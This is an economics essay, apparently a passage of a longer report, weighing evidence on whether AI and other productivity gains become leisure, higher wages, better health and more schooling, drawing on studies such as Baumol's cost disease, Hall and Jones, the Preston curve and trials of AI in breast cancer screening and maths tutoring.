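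The formula above, applied to pay instead of productivity, implies that a 72% rise would shorten a 40-hour week by about four hours, and a 9% rise by about 40 minutes. Stagnant pay could therefore explain much of why American hours stopped falling. It can't be the whole explanation, because well-paid Americans got large raises and still work long hours.

In *Productivity and Pay* (2018), Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers tested whether American pay grew faster when productivity did. Between 1973 and 2016, an extra percentage point of productivity growth went with an extra 0.7 to 1 point of growth in the median worker's pay. For production workers and others without managerial duties, the figure was 0.4 to 0.7 points.

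Both findings can be true. Suppose productivity growth of 1.5% a year pushes typical pay up by 1.2%, while weaker unions and other changes push it down by 1%. Pay then rises by only 0.2% a year, but it would have fallen by 1% a year if productivity had stagnated. Bivens and Mishel emphasise the downward push and blame it largely on policy. Stansbury and Summers also tested whether technology was responsible. If it were, the gap between pay and productivity should have widened faster when productivity grew quickly, but they found little evidence of that.

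The evidence from 1973–2016 gives some reason to hope that AI will raise wages, although the technologies of that period replaced less human work than AI might. So far, AI's effect on pay has been too small to detect. Humlum and Vestergaard found no average effect on earnings in Denmark, even among workers who used chatbots daily or reported large gains from them.

People who worry about AI and wages often point to Britain's Industrial Revolution. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840 while real wages rose by only 12%, as profits took a larger share of income. Gregory Clark, using different data on wages and prices, found larger gains for workers.

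Crafts concludes that the period is not a template for a general-purpose technology that badly harms workers' living standards. In later work on wages, he argued that labour's share of income changed little. Wages grew about as fast as productivity relative to the prices of what employers sold, but more slowly relative to the prices of what workers bought. For example, a cotton mill's workers could receive the same share of its sales as before and still struggle if bread became more expensive relative to cloth. Crafts also found that productivity grew slowly, so there was little extra income for anyone.

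If Crafts is right, early industrial Britain is weak evidence that AI will depress wages. But it still gives reason to doubt that productivity gains from AI will become leisure. The historian Hans-Joachim Voth used the testimony of court witnesses to work out when people had been at work, and found that Londoners worked longer hours in 1800 than around 1760.

### Whether AI users work fewer hours

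Many people say AI saves them time. Euro area workers who use it save a median of three hours a week, according to a European Central Bank survey reported in Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) found that 31% of recent users had saved one to two hours that week and another 30% had saved three or more. These surveys measure how much longer the same work would have taken without AI, but most people who finish a task early have to stay at work.

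In Denmark, 85% of chatbot users told Humlum and Vestergaard that they spent the saved time on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. A mid-2025 survey of 5,512 South Korean workers had different results. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found that AI had cut users' active working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Those who saved more time did not produce more, and Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job. Workers who saved time were also more satisfied. Productivity statistics miss this benefit, but most people value leisure at work less than time off.

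Employers may take back some of the time AI saves. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 20,000 US workers in *AI and Time at Work*. In workplaces where almost everyone used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work since it became available, compared with 25% where only a few people used it. Workers sometimes fill the time with more work themselves. Counts describes an eight-month study of a 200-person technology company whose employees took on more tasks and worked into more hours of the day, often without being asked.

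Some studies even find that AI users work longer. ActivTrak, which sells employee-monitoring software, tracked more than 9,100 people from April to September 2026. *Employees Who Use AI End Up Working Vastly More Time Per Day* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that heavy AI users had active workdays of 8.4 to 9.1 hours, compared with 7.6 for people who didn't use AI. But busy people have more reason to try AI, so the heavy users may have worked long days before they started using it.

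*AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the diaries of about 124,000 Americans from 2004 to 2023 to compare jobs before and after ChatGPT. It ranks occupations by how closely their tasks match the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT's release, weekly working time rose by 3.75 hours more in an occupation at the 75th percentile of this ranking than in one at the 25th. The increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power, or where competition forced firms to pass their gains on to customers. Jiang and colleagues argue that these workers had little new income to spend on leisure, so the income effect was weak.

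The explanation is sensible, but the estimate is too large to attribute to AI alone. Even in 2026, generative AI was involved in only about 6% of US working hours, or about 2.4 hours of a 40-hour week. Changes in remote work after the pandemic may also have affected the same office jobs. The Danish payroll records, which showed no change in users' hours, are better evidence, although they can miss unpaid evening work. There is no good evidence yet that AI has shortened the working week, and only weak evidence that it has lengthened it.

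### If labour's share of income falls

Average hourly pay equals output per hour multiplied by labour's share of income. If AI raised output per hour by 10% but labour's share fell from 60% to 54.5%, average pay would not rise.

In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would have been without AI, and labour's share of it falls from 60% to 45%. Total pay is therefore about 1% lower (0.45 × 1.32 = 0.594, compared with 0.60), while income from capital is about 80% higher. People who own a lot of shares could afford to retire early, but people who live on their wages could afford no more free time than before.

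Hours would still fall in this scenario, but mostly because nearly 12% of workers would be unemployed. Baker (2026), in *Big Insight for the AI Will Take All the Jobs Gang*, argues that even a huge rise in productivity need not cause mass unemployment, because a country can shorten its working weeks and years instead. If unemployment would otherwise rise from 4% to 12%, spreading the remaining work evenly would keep it at 4%, with a week of about 36 hours and 40 minutes instead of 40 hours. But a laid-off office clerk can't take over a nurse's spare hours, so shorter weeks would absorb only part of the loss.

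Governments could also share out the income. In the extreme scenario, a tax that took a third of the extra capital income and divided it equally among workers would add about 18% to average pay. This payment would have an income effect but no substitution effect, because it would make people richer without raising the pay they give up for each hour off. It should therefore increase leisure more than a wage rise of the same size. But the tax could discourage investment or drive it abroad. Wider ownership, for example through pension funds or a public investment fund, would spread capital income without a new tax, but people would need to own the shares before the gains arrived.

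Since 1982, Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend, usually between $1,000 and $2,000 a person, from a fund built on oil revenue. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found that the payments did not reduce the share of Alaskans with a job but raised the share who worked part-time by 1.8 percentage points. Larger payments might have a larger effect on work, but nobody has tested them across a whole economy for long enough to know.

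## How productivity gains become health and education

A more productive society can gain leisure by working less, but better health and more education still require people to nurse patients and teach children. Productivity gains can help in three ways. Richer households and governments can buy more care and schooling. Hospitals and schools can become more productive, so the same staff treat or teach more people. New knowledge, such as how cholera spreads, can improve health at any level of income.

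### Why nurses and teachers become more expensive

In some jobs, the work is what the customer is paying for. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) points out that people buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours of labour went into it, but parents worry when a class grows to 50 pupils. Manufacturers can therefore keep cutting the labour in each product, while schools can't do the same without seeming to get worse. Wages in the two sectors still have to rise roughly together, or teachers would leave for better-paid work. The resulting rise in the cost of teaching is an example of what economists call Baumol's cost disease. If a teacher's pay rises by 2% a year and the class stays the same size, the cost of teaching each pupil doubles in about 35 years.

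Suppose a country has 100 workers, who all earn the same. Ten teach and the other 90 make one unit of goods each, so the ten teachers cost ten units. Output per worker then doubles in the factories but not in the schools. Wages double too, and the same ten teachers now cost 20 units. But the country makes 180 units of goods instead of 90, so teaching still takes 10% of its income and everyone can buy twice as many goods.

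This is why Baumol argued, in an op-ed republished by NYU Stern, that such services "will never become unaffordable to society". He went further in a book quoted in The Incidental Economist's *The Cost Disease*, writing that people will be able to afford more and better health care and education despite the rising cost. That is true, but in his model the extra services need extra staff. For teaching to grow as fast as goods, the country in the example would have to move about eight workers from factories to schools. Both outputs would then rise by 82%, and teaching would take 18% of income instead of 10%.

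Moving workers this way slows economic growth. In Baumol's model, if service productivity never rises and service output keeps pace with goods output, the economy's growth rate equals productivity growth in the goods sector multiplied by the share of workers still employed there. If 18% of workers teach and factory productivity grows by 3%, the economy grows by about 2.5%. The bottleneck argument about AI works the same way.

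Prices have moved much as Baumol predicted. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease*, a 2023 review, shows that US prices for health care, education and childcare rose much faster than average between 1990 and 2020, while clothing, food and televisions became relatively cheaper. Critics object that statisticians overlook improvements in the quality of services. Such an error would not affect growth rates if it were constant, as the review notes, but it may not be constant if medicine is improving faster than it used to.

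The review also stresses that society as a whole can afford these services even when some families cannot. If nurses' pay doubles along with average income, a family whose income has risen by just 10% will find a nurse's time much harder to afford. Such families depend on public hospitals and schools, which depend on voters' willingness to pay higher taxes.

### Why health spending rises with income

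The cost disease explains why care gets more expensive, but not why people want so much more of it. Hall and Jones offer a reason in *The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending*. Health care's share of US spending rose from 5.2% in 1950 to 15.4% in 2000, while life expectancy rose from 68.2 to 76.9 years. In the simplest version of their model, a person's lifetime well-being is the number of years they live multiplied by the value of each year. A third car adds less to the value of a year than the first did, but extra years do not lose their value in the same way.

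For example, suppose the value of a year of life is 5 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's average is 1. Doubling consumption raises the value of each year from 4 to 4.5, or by 12.5%. Doubling it again raises the value to 4.75, or by only 5.6%. Living 10% longer raises lifetime well-being by 10% in either case. A person would therefore choose the first doubling over the longer life, but not the second.

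Hall and Jones express the best way to divide spending as a ratio:

health spending ÷ other spending = health elasticity ÷ consumption elasticity

The health elasticity is the percentage by which life expectancy rises when health spending rises by 1%. The consumption elasticity is the percentage by which the value of a year of life rises when consumption rises by 1%. In the example, the consumption elasticity falls from 0.25 to 0.11 the first time consumption doubles. If the health elasticity stayed at 0.03, the best share of spending to devote to health would rise from 11% to 21%.

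Using realistic inputs, Hall and Jones project that the best share of GDP for the United States to spend on health will probably exceed 30% by the middle of the century. This supports the premise that productivity gains lead to better health, since people who become richer have good reason to spend much of the gain on living longer. Health's share of GDP has risen in nearly every advanced country, so the peculiarities of American insurance can't be the main explanation for the rise. But the projection assumes that more spending will keep extending life. It also describes what a country should spend, and a real health system can spend that much and waste part of it.

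### The Preston curve

In 1975 the demographer Samuel Preston plotted countries' life expectancy against their income per person. The resulting Preston curve rises steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones. Preston also found that the whole curve had shifted upwards over time, so people were living longer at any given income. Higher income therefore could not be the only cause of longer lives, because it would only have moved countries along a fixed curve.

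According to *Mortality and development revisited* (1985), a country in the 1960s had a life expectancy 9.7 years higher, on average, than a country with the same income in the 1930s. *The Determinants of Mortality* (Cutler, Deaton and Lleras-Muney, 2006) reports Preston's estimate that rising income alone explained about 15% of the increase in life expectancy between those decades. If the 9.7 years made up the other 85%, rising income added less than two years.

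Later work makes the split less clear. In 1980 Preston attributed about half of the gain in developing countries outside China to income, literacy and food supply together, and the rest to public health measures. He recognised that these causes overlap, because richer or better-educated people may adopt such measures more easily.

The economic historian Leandro Prados de la Escosura finds, in data covering 150 years, that life expectancy rises with income and that the curve shifts upward over time. He also finds that the curve does not flatten at high incomes when life expectancy is measured on a scale that gives more weight to gains that are harder to achieve. Rich countries may therefore gain more from growth than Preston's original curve suggests.

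### What made people live longer

England's experience shows how weak the link between growth and health can be. Life expectancy stayed at about 41 years from 1820 to 1870, when the country was industrialising fastest and steam was making its largest contribution to growth. Cutler and colleagues blame this mostly on the spread of disease in crowded, dirty cities. After 1870, life expectancy rose almost continuously, reaching 50 in the first decade of the twentieth century.

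Cutler and colleagues divide the fall in death rates into three phases. From about 1750 to 1850, better food and economic growth may have played a large part, though historians dispute this. Before 1750, for example, English aristocrats presumably ate better than everyone else but lived no longer. From the late nineteenth century, clean water, sewers and advice about hygiene mattered more, especially once doctors accepted that germs cause disease. Since the 1930s, the main cause has been medicine, starting with vaccines and antibiotics. Fewer deaths from heart disease and strokes account for 70% of the seven years of life expectancy that Americans gained between 1960 and 2000, and medical advances may explain up to two-thirds of the fall in those deaths.

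Cutler and colleagues cite a finding that water purification explains half of the fall in US mortality in the first third of the twentieth century, but a later reanalysis by Mark Anderson, Kerwin Charles and Daniel Rees found a much smaller effect. Even so, income alone does not explain well when mortality fell, because death rates began to fall at around the same time in several European countries whose economies had started to grow at very different times.

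### Whether productivity is the main route to health

Some poor countries have achieved long life expectancy without first becoming productive. In 2000, China's income per person was about the same as the United States' in the 1880s, but its life expectancy of about 72 years was close to the American figure for 1970. Almost all of China's post-war fall in infant deaths came before its economic growth accelerated after 1980. Cuba has a widely admired network of local doctors despite a very weak economy.

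These cases fit a broader pattern. Cutler and colleagues report that, between 1960 and 2000, life expectancy rose hardly any more in countries that grew faster. This held over periods of 10, 20 and 40 years. Supporters of the income explanation could reply that better health lets more children survive, and that the larger population can reduce income per person for a time. This could hide a real benefit from growth, but only if the two effects cancelled out almost exactly.

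The United States shows the limits of income at the rich end of the scale. The health research organisation KFF puts its life expectancy in 2023 at 78.4 years, compared with an average of 82.5 in similarly wealthy countries, although it spends nearly twice as much per person on health. Part of the gap comes from deaths that hospitals can do little to prevent, such as those from guns, car crashes and drug overdoses. Americans still live much longer than people in most poor countries, so their record doesn't show that income is irrelevant. But a further rise in output will not close the gap with France or Japan unless it reduces the deaths that cause it.

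Cashell calls rising productivity "the single most important factor behind rising living standards", but he measures living standards by GDP per person, so the claim is nearly true by definition. It doesn't follow that productivity is also the most important factor behind health, which can improve while GDP stays the same.

Defenders of the premise can reply that medical knowledge is a form of technical progress. Cutler and colleagues tentatively name scientific and technical advance as the "ultimate determinant of health", and say that income prompts some of it. Rich countries had spent a long time developing the cheap measures, such as vaccines and antibiotics, that spread through poor countries after the Second World War. Richer countries can pay more scientists, and their patients give drug companies a reason to invest. On this view, productivity growth in rich countries helped fund the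 medical advances that lengthened lives in China and Cuba.

The reply is partly right, because for the world as a whole it is hard to imagine modern medicine without modern industry. But technical progress includes more than productivity growth. When a mother learns to boil her baby's bottles, the child is more likely to survive, yet output per hour doesn't change. Science can raise both health and productivity without either causing the other. A single country's health also depends on whether its government uses existing knowledge. Diarrhoea still killed about 1.8 million people in 2002, although a very cheap mixture of salts, sugar and water treats the dehydration.

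Markets alone are unlikely to provide enough vaccination or schooling. A vaccinated child also protects the neighbours' children, but the parents don't count that benefit when they decide what to pay. IZA World of Labor lists public health and primary education as likely cases where governments can help supply the right amount. A productivity boom would give governments more money for both, but they would still have to choose to spend it that way.

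### Education and income

People in richer countries spend more years at school. Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, in *A New Data Set of Educational Attainment in the World* (2013), estimate that in 2010 people aged 15 and over had about 11 years of schooling in advanced economies and 7 in developing ones. But schooling has also increased at any given income, much as life expectancy has. In 1950, people had about 6 years of schooling in advanced economies and 2 in developing ones. By 2010, developing countries had more schooling than advanced economies had in 1950, and many of them reached that level with lower incomes than advanced economies had then.

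Countries everywhere spend a fairly similar share of income on education. Public spending is roughly 3 to 4% of GDP in low-income countries and around 5% in high-income ones, according to World Bank data. Richer countries get less extra teaching than their higher spending suggests, because teachers' pay rises with national income, an effect known as the cost disease. If one country is ten times as rich as another and pays its teachers ten times as much, the same share of income hires the same number of teachers per person in both.

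Rich countries can give each child more schooling, partly because they have fewer children. If 20% of the population is school-age instead of 40%, the same number of teachers can give each child twice as much attention. Higher pay also means fewer families need a 14-year-old's wages. This may be one of the more important ways productivity leads to education, because the main cost of staying in school is often the income a pupil gives up.

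Higher education fits Baumol's account more closely. He noted in 1967 that colleges were taking a growing share of income, because families would pay almost any fee for a degree that led to a good job. He expected costs to keep rising as long as the rest of the economy became more productive and college teaching did not.

Education also raises productivity, so the link between schooling and income overstates how much income increases schooling. In *Returns to Investment in Education* (2018), George Psacharopoulos and Harry Patrinos found that each extra year of schooling goes with about 9% higher earnings on average. Some of that difference arises because able people tend to study longer, or because employers treat a degree as a sign of ability. In *Where Has All the Education Gone?* (2001), Lant Pritchett found that countries where schooling increased most did not have faster growth in output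 per worker. One explanation is that many children spent more years in school without learning much.

The US growth figures suggest a real but modest effect, with a more skilled workforce adding only about 0.3 percentage points a year.

Education improves health too. Cutler and colleagues cite research showing that people lived longer in US states that introduced compulsory schooling early, and that women had healthier babies in counties where a college had opened. Healthier children also learn more. In Kenya, treating pupils for intestinal worms improved their schooling. A country can therefore start with cheap public health measures or primary schools and become more productive partly as a result, which reverses the order the premise describes.

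### AI in hospitals and classrooms

AI could weaken the cost disease by letting each nurse, doctor or teacher help more people without lowering quality. The best evidence for this in health care comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to standard breast cancer screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software rated each scan for risk, and usually only the riskiest scans went to two radiologists.

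Veronica Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Each reading therefore covered about 1.8 times as many women. Radiologists using AI also found 29% more cancers, with a similar rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. But in January 2026 Jessie Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that fewer women in the AI group had a cancer diagnosed between screenings (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76). The difference could be due to chance, but the trial gave good evidence that AI screening was at least not much worse.

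This is a large gain in productivity without an obvious loss of quality, which Baumol thought such services rarely achieve. But it covers only a small part of medicine. If reading scans took up 1% of a hospital's staff time, cutting it by 44% would free less than half a percent of the total. Much of the remaining time goes on work such as washing, moving and reassuring patients, which software can't do.

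*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, reports less encouraging results from a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils in Turkish secondary schools. The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise maths with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor designed to give hints instead of answers, or with only their books and notes. Compared with pupils who had no AI, those with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems, and those with the tutor scored 127% higher. All the pupils then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same.

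Many pupils had used the ordinary chatbot to get answers, so they finished more problems and learned less. A school that measured productivity by completed exercises would have recorded a large gain. The trial took place in 2023, and a better tutor built on a current model might improve learning. But better models are also better at doing pupils' homework, so they won't automatically solve the problem.

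The contrast between the two trials suggests that AI will raise productivity sooner in services like radiology, where someone else can do the work for the patient, than in education, where pupils have to do the learning themselves.

### How closely welfare follows GDP

Even if higher productivity doesn't cause most improvements in health, GDP might still be a good guide to how well people live. *Beyond GDP?* (Jones and Klenow, 2010) tests this with a measure that combines consumption, leisure, life expectancy and inequality. Imagine a person who will live in a given country but doesn't know whether they will be rich or poor there, or how long they will live. The measure is the fraction of American consumption that would make that person equally willing to live in the United States.

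In the simplest version, the answer λ for a country is given by:

log λ = [(e − e_US) ÷ e_US] × u + log(c ÷ c_US) + [v − v_US] − ½(σ² − σ²_US)

Here e is life expectancy, u is the value of a year of life in that country, c is average consumption, v is the value of leisure, and σ² measures how unequal consumption is. Terms marked "US" are the American figures. Suppose a country has half of American consumption, a life expectancy 10% lower, a u of 4, and the same leisure and inequality. Then log λ is −0.4 − 0.69 = −1.09, so λ is about 0.34. Shorter lives reduce the country's welfare from 50% of the American level to 34%.

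France, by contrast, is closer to the United States after the adjustment. In 2005, its GDP per person was 67% of the American figure and its consumption per person only 60%. Longer lives, more leisure and lower inequality each added roughly 10 percentage points, which brought French welfare to 92% of the American level.

Across countries, the measure has a correlation of 0.98 with GDP per person, yet in the 13 countries with the most detailed data it typically differs from GDP per person by about 35%. The correlation is still high because incomes vary so widely. If one country is 20 times as rich as another, a 35% adjustment hardly changes the comparison. GDP per person is therefore a good guide for comparing living standards in Germany and Malawi, but a poor one for France and the United States. The correlation also doesn't show that higher income causes longer lives.

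Jones and Klenow also leave illness, the natural environment and political freedom out of their measure, which has no separate term for education. They apply one set of preferences to everyone, although people may differ in how they value an extra year of life or an extra hour of leisure.

Between the 1980s and the mid-2000s, welfare on this measure grew by an average of 3.1% a year, compared with 2.1% for income. Rising life expectancy added more than one percentage point a year to welfare growth in most of the world, with sub-Saharan Africa the main exception. A productivity boom would add one point a year to growth in output per hour, so by this measure people gained at least as much from living longer as they would from a boom of the same length.
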